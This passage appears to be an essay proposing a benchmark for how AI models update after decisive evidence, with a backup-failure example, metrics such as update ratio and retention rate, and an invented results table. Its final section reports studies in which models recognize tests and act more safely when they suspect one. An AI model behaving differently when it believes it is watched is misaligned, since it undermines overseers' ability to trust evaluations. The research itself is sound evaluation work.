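Radiologists similarly sometimes report that a disease "cannot be excluded", which is literally true of many diseases after almost any scan. The phrase might mean that the radiologist saw something suspicious, that the image was too blurred to judge, or that this kind of scan could never have detected the disease. The physician who ordered the scan needs to know which, because a suspicious shadow may call for a biopsy, while a blurred image may only call for another scan. Radiologists also have a reason to use the phrase defensively, because a missed tumor is easier to trace to a report than an unnecessary follow-up is.

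"Cannot be excluded" is easier to justify in radiology than in the backup example. A radiologist may not know the patient's history or blood results, so it can make sense to mention a disease that the physician can rule out. The assistant already has the login result, so it is more like a radiologist who reads a clear follow-up scan and copies "cannot be excluded" from the previous report.

### When the old explanation deserves a mention

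Some improbable explanations still deserve a caveat, if their probability times the harm of missing them exceeds the harm of distracting the user. In an invented example, a user says a carbon monoxide alarm is making a noise. The assistant tells everyone to go outside, because the alarm may have detected gas. The user then reports that the alarm chirps once a minute and displays a low-battery symbol. Suppose this lowers the probability of gas to 1 percent, the same as the probability of an expired password after the log line and the login.

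At that probability, checking the password wasn't worth a minute of the user's time. For the alarm, suppose that airing the house and asking whether anyone feels ill takes 5 minutes, and that missing a leak would mean losing 10,000 minutes (about a week) of healthy life on average. The caveat is then worth making if the probability of a leak is above 0.05 percent, and here it is 20 times that.

The assistant should still say that the battery is almost certainly the cause. It can add that a weak battery makes the alarm unreliable, and that everyone should leave if anyone has a headache or feels dizzy. The user then knows why the caveat is there and when to act on it, which they wouldn't learn from "It could still be carbon monoxide" alone.

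### What a habitual caveat costs the reader

A reader usually sees only the words and has to guess whether the assistant means them. Terranova and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each of several hedged answers might express. The average range for English was 23 percentage points wide, and for some phrases across the seven languages, one person's range didn't overlap with another's. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the mismatch between wording and accuracy by estimating how often answers that sound a certain way are right, then rewriting each answer with hedges to match. This can correct the strength of a claim, but it wouldn't necessarily remove a second claim that doesn't belong in the reply.

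Caveats given out of habit are also less informative. Suppose an assistant mentions its old diagnosis in 95 percent of replies when that diagnosis is still plausible, and in 80 percent when the evidence has refuted it. The mention then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so a reader who gave the old diagnosis a probability of 5 percent should raise it to about 6 percent. That change is too small to justify the sentence. A reader who learns to skip such sentences will also miss the warning about carbon monoxide.

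Readers who take every suggestion seriously lose time. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes a programmer who gave a model some faulty code and got back a list of problems, some of them irrelevant, with several possible fixes. The programmer tried the suggestions one by one, became frustrated, and gave up before reaching the correct one. The study also found that the model often listed solutions without indicating which were likely to work. It advises programmers to rank the suggestions themselves, which is hard for someone who asked the model because they didn't know the cause.

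## How to test for clean updating

The following test would catch an assistant that names the full disk as the cause but still recommends checking the password. The test is a proposal, not an established benchmark, but it combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

### Cases with a known right answer

To say that a model updated too little, a researcher has to know how much it should have updated. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, planned 23,400 measurements of how models' probabilities change in response to one new sentence. The sentences were labeled only as strengthening or weakening a claim, so Jhang could check the direction of each change but makes no claim about how large it should have been.

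The proposed test would put the numbers in the prompt. For the failed backup, the prompt could include service records of 1,000 earlier failures that began the same way, 800 caused by an expired password and 200 by a full disk. The records would also show that the log line and the successful login appear together in 0.2 percent of password failures and 80 percent of disk failures. A monitoring tool that the prompt describes as never wrong would report both the log line and the login. The probability of an expired password should then fall from 80 percent to 1 percent.

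The model has to receive every number used to calculate the ideal answer. In a movie-rating task, Samanta and colleagues gave models only the average rating that each type of user gave each film, but calculated the ideal answer from the full spread of ratings. They therefore expected some gap between the models' answers and the ideal answer.

When the prompt supplies the numbers, the test partly measures arithmetic, which recent reasoning models do well. A second set of cases should leave the numbers out, as real users do, and include only evidence that several experts independently consider decisive. If the old explanation starts at 80 percent, a likelihood ratio above 76 brings it below the 5 percent threshold for a caveat. If every expert's estimate of the ratio is above 76, the researcher can score the model's answers and caveats, but not the exact size of its update.

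The opening facts should always make the wrong explanation the best first guess, so that a competent model will give that answer without the researcher planting it. Planting a mistake is risky because a model may not treat it as its own. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma usually abandoned a planted answer that was obviously wrong.

### Five conditions

The researcher saves the conversation just after the model's first answer and continues copies of it in different ways. The fresh-context and colleague conditions need separate conversations.

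| Condition | What the model sees before its final reply | Correct probability of the password |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | All the facts in one message, with no earlier diagnosis | 1% |
| Own answer | The opening facts, its own diagnosis, then the decisive evidence | 1% |
| Colleague's answer | The opening facts, the same diagnosis credited to a colleague, then the decisive evidence | 1% |
| Filler | The opening facts, its own diagnosis, then a message that is equally likely under either cause | 80% |
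| Insistence | The opening facts, its own diagnosis, then a user who insists it is the disk but has learned nothing new | 80% |

The fresh context contains no earlier answer that could bias the model. If the model still gives the password a 10 percent probability, it has misjudged the evidence or made an arithmetic error.

Comparing the own-answer condition with the fresh context measures the effect of the conversation, much as MINT does by presenting the same medical cases in stages and all at once. The difference combines the effect of the earlier diagnosis with the effect of splitting the facts over several messages. If it is large, the researcher could separate the two effects by adding a version in which the assistant's first reply is only "Noted."

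The colleague's answer shows whether it matters who wrote the diagnosis. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed identical exam answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked six open models how confident they were in each. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the models were asked. The gap varied widely between models. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident.

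In the proposed test, the user would quote the colleague's diagnosis word for word, and the assistant would acknowledge it in a short neutral reply to keep the number of turns the same. The prompt should specify that the colleague saw only the opening facts. Otherwise, a model could rightly treat the diagnosis as extra evidence and give it some weight.

The filler could be a log line recording that the job started at 2 a.m. Some models change their answers whenever the user sends another message, and in the own-answer condition this would look like a response to evidence. Filler also reveals the opposite error, found among the physicians in Kostopoulou's study, of treating a neutral fact as support for the leading diagnosis.

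The insistence condition adds pressure to that extra message. The user argues for the disk, which is also the conclusion the decisive evidence supports, so a model that distinguishes evidence from pressure should update substantially in the own-answer condition and not update in this one. An ordinary user's opinion carries some information, so the prompt needs to specify that this user knows only what is already in the conversation.

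### When the answer should stay the same

In some cases, the model should have to keep its answer, as in some versions of the stick-or-switch method. In one kind, the new fact is only twice as likely if the disk is full as it is if the password is the problem. The probability that the password is the problem falls from 80 to 67 percent, so it is still the best answer. In another kind, the user withdraws one supporting fact, but the others are enough to support the conclusion.

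The test also needs cases where a caveat is appropriate, or a model could do well by never mentioning a second cause. The researcher can create these cases by adding the 5 percent doubt about the source, from the earlier example, to the records. The same evidence then leaves a 17 percent chance that the password is the cause, and the reply should mention that possibility.

### What to measure

The update ratio compares the change in the model's belief with the change that the evidence warrants:

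update ratio = observed change in log-odds / warranted change in log-odds

If the model's probability for the password falls from 80 percent to 17 percent when it should have fallen to 1 percent, its base-10 log odds have fallen by 1.29 instead of 2.60. The ratio of observed to warranted change is therefore about 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model over-updated, and a negative ratio means it moved the wrong way. The ratio is undefined for filler or insistence, because the warranted change is zero. Across many cases, dividing the total observed change by the total warranted change is better than averaging the separate ratios, which can become very large when little change was warranted.

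Neither the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient nor the Martingale Score that He and colleagues use measures what share of the warranted change a model makes.

The history effect is the probability of the old hypothesis in the dialogue minus its probability in the fresh context. If the model gives the password hypothesis 17 percent in the dialogue and 3 percent in the fresh context, the effect is 14 points. The correct probability in this example is 1 percent, so the model is 16 points too high in the dialogue and 2 points too high in the fresh context, where it has no earlier answer.

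The retention rate is the share of replies that still name the refuted hypothesis as the cause or tell the user to check or fix it. A reply that mentions the password only to explain why it isn't the problem doesn't count.

The rate of warranted change is how often the model changes its answer when it should. The rate of unwarranted change is how often it changes an answer it should have kept, including after filler or insistence.

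### Three invented models

The table gives made-up results for three models. One updates too little, one updates on almost anything, and one updates cleanly. The probabilities are for the old hypothesis after decisive evidence arrives.

| Measure | Stubborn | Yielding | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct after decisive evidence | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Probability in the fresh context | 3% | 1% | 1% |
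| Probability after its own answer | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability after a colleague's identical answer | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Update ratio after its own answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| History effect | 14 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Retention rate | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| Changed its answer after filler | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Changed its answer after insistence | 2% | 85% | 3% |
| Changed its answer after weak evidence | 3% | 60% | 4% |

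All three models name the right cause equally often after decisive evidence. Because there are only two possible causes and every first answer is wrong, the rate of correct answers is also the rate of warranted change. The stubborn model's 17 percent is well below half, so it names the disk and gets credit. But in nine out of ten replies it also sends the user back to the password.

The yielding model does badly once the test includes cases in which the answer should stay the same. With equal numbers of decisive, filler, insistence and weak-evidence cases, its overall accuracy is 58 percent. The stubborn model scores 97.5 percent, slightly above the clean model's 97. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore put the stubborn model first, even though its users would waste the most time on passwords that work.

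The stubborn model's probability is 17 percent after its own diagnosis and 5 percent after the same words from a colleague, so 12 of the 14 points depend on who wrote the diagnosis. A developer might reduce this effect by presenting the model's old diagnosis to it as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving an answer into the user's turn made models' confidence more accurate, but they did not test whether it helps models respond to later evidence.

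### Getting a usable probability

If the researcher asks the model for a probability during the conversation, the answer becomes part of the transcript and may anchor the model's reply. It is safer to let the model reply freely in one copy of the conversation and ask for the probability in another.

Stated probabilities may be nearly useless for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. When Jhang asked the three models in the main experiment for a single number, 25 to 42 percent of their answers were also extreme, at 5 percent or less or 95 percent or more. A model that starts at 100 percent can't raise its estimate, however strong the supporting evidence.

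Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced these extreme answers to between 4 and 14 percent. But it also shrank the models' updates, by 43 percent for Qwen3-8B and 68 percent for OLMo-2-7B, but only about 10 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher who used this method on a small model could mistake the effect of the question for under-updating. The history effect is less vulnerable to this mistake than the update ratio, since the same question would distort both probabilities being compared.

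Token probabilities have a different weakness, which is that they can change with the preceding text even when the answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token probability was 15 percent after a bare question and 73 percent after the prompt that had produced them. Most of this difference came from the wording of the instructions. In the proposed test, the preceding text has to differ between conditions, so part of a measured history effect could come from the text itself and not from a change in belief. The word "password" may also become more likely because the assistant has already written it.

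Samanta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking the model to choose a lettered option and measuring the probability of the letter. They repeat the question with the options in different positions, so that a preference for "A" cancels out. Kim and Kang did not test dialogues, closed models or models that reason before answering. For most leading models of late 2026, stated probabilities are more practical, and lettered options can serve as a check where a developer provides token probabilities.

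Log-odds create a problem for probabilities near 0 and 1. If a model gives the password a probability of 0 percent, the log-odds are minus infinity, even though the 0 may be a rounded figure. Researchers usually clip such probabilities, which means replacing the 0 with a small positive number. Filbry and colleagues clip at one in a million. In the backup case, that would turn an answer of 0 percent into an update ratio of 2.5, which looks like severe over-updating. Clipping at 1 percent would make the ratio 1.0, a perfect score.

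The researcher can ask how many of 10,000 similar failures would be due to the password, which lets the model distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent. The researcher should also choose the clipping limit before the test and report whether a different limit changes the results.

### Separating effects from noise

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher has to run each condition several times. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models to judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. The models gave different verdicts on identical prompts in 4 to 13 percent of cases. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range. A researcher may therefore learn little from a 5 percent rate of unwarranted change without knowing how often the model's answer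 changes when the prompt stays the same.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 percent of verdicts, and letting the models answer freely, without a list of verdicts, changed 55 percent. Part of the 55 percent reflects the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories. Still, a researcher who words the final request differently in two conditions could easily mistake the effect of the wording for that of the evidence.

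Before the main experiment, Jhang also fixed the hypotheses, the smallest effects worth reporting and the rules for handling missing answers. This is especially important in a test with five conditions and several measures, because a researcher who chooses among them afterward will probably find something that looks significant.

### Deciding whether a caveat remains

Someone has to read the replies to measure the retention rate, because counting words is quick but inadequate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure how confident a text sounds by subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps" from the number of words such as "clearly", per 100 words. That works for overall tone, but "Clearly the disk is full, and you should definitely renew the password too" would score as very confident even though it retains the old explanation.

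Another language model can label replies by their meaning, but its labels need checking. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 models reply when a user challenges a fixed first answer. A language model labeled each claim as maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced. Where two human annotators agreed, the labeling model matched them only 45 percent of the time. With two labels, one for maintained or softened and one for abandoned or replaced, it matched them 85 percent of the time.

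This is a reason to measure the retention rate with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply presents the password as a possible cause or tells the user to act on it, but it doesn't validate that question. A reply that names the disk as the cause but also suggests checking the password has replaced its main claim and kept part of the old one. Alnasser's two labels were not designed to capture that mix.

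The judge should also ignore politeness. In Alnasser's data, 59 percent of replies with an explicit apology still maintained the original claim. An assistant can write "You're right, sorry about that" and then repeat its advice to reset the password.

Human readers find some of these judgments hard too. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), three people labeled whether an agent had recognized that its evidence conflicted. They agreed on 76 percent of the examples, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 70 percent. The researchers deliberately included difficult examples, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

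Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low retention rate. Suppose it misses 15 percent of leftover caveats and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean replies. If a model really leaves a caveat in 5 percent of replies, the judge will report

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.1375

or about 14 percent, mostly false alarms. If people have labeled a sample of replies, the researcher can estimate both error rates and correct the figure:

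true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5 percent. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes for every model. The researcher should check this, since one model's style may be easier to read than another's.

A judge's own opinion may also affect how it reads a hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models translated words such as "unlikely" into numbers much as people do. In that work, the models' beliefs about the statement distorted the result. A judge that considers expired passwords a common problem might read "unlikely" as a higher probability than the assistant intended. Replacing the names of the causes with neutral labels before the judge sees the reply would reduce this risk.

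Before seeing any replies, the researcher also has to decide which caveats are justified. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo recommend this for medical cases in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), with a scoring key that separates mandatory safety warnings from useful but non-essential ones. Their rubric gives a low score to a generic "please consult a doctor" that doesn't address the actual uncertainty. They have not yet tested whether different raters would apply it consistently.

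### Leaked cases and artificial conversations

Once a test is public, its cases may end up in training data, and a model could then remember that the disk was the answer. The researcher can reduce this risk by generating fictional machines with invented faults, much as Filbry and colleagues did with proteins, and could publish the program that generates them while keeping the cases used for scoring private. Each cause should be the right final answer equally often, so that a model gains no advantage by always choosing the second explanation.

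Invented machines and a fixed script make the dialogues less realistic. Alnasser and colleagues used template challenges such as "That's completely false" and describe their data as a controlled simulation, not a sample of real disagreements. Real users mix facts with guesses and may not notice that a log line matters.

Letting the assistant take part in the conversation can also affect the results. Samanta and colleagues presented the same social conflicts to models that either conversed with the user or only observed the evidence, and the models that conversed favored the user more. A test that scripts every assistant message could miss this effect. A sensible second stage would replay real troubleshooting conversations, with the users' permission, in which a later repair confirmed the cause. The researcher would no longer have the exact likelihoods but could still compare retention rates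 with those from the invented cases.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognizing a test could make a model look either better or worse than it is in ordinary use. In an updating test, a suspicious model might pay unusual attention to the log line because it looks like the clue to the puzzle, or it might distrust the line as a trick.

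The evidence about how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that three open models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning mentioned a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate of unsafe behavior was 24 percent with such a remark and 39 percent without one. The episodes may have differed in other ways, so the remark may not have caused the difference.

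*SayDo* also found that models suspected a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes but only 6 percent of those in which they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, and controlling a robot is very different from troubleshooting a backup. But if models in the proposed design are also more suspicious of the single message in the fresh context than of the dialogue, that difference would account for part of the history effect.

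The researcher could count how often the model mentions being tested in each condition, though a model may recognize a test without saying so. A more direct check is to tell the model in half the runs that it is taking a test. If the history effect or the retention rate changes, recognizing a test affects the model's behavior, and the measurements may not describe how it treats ordinary users.
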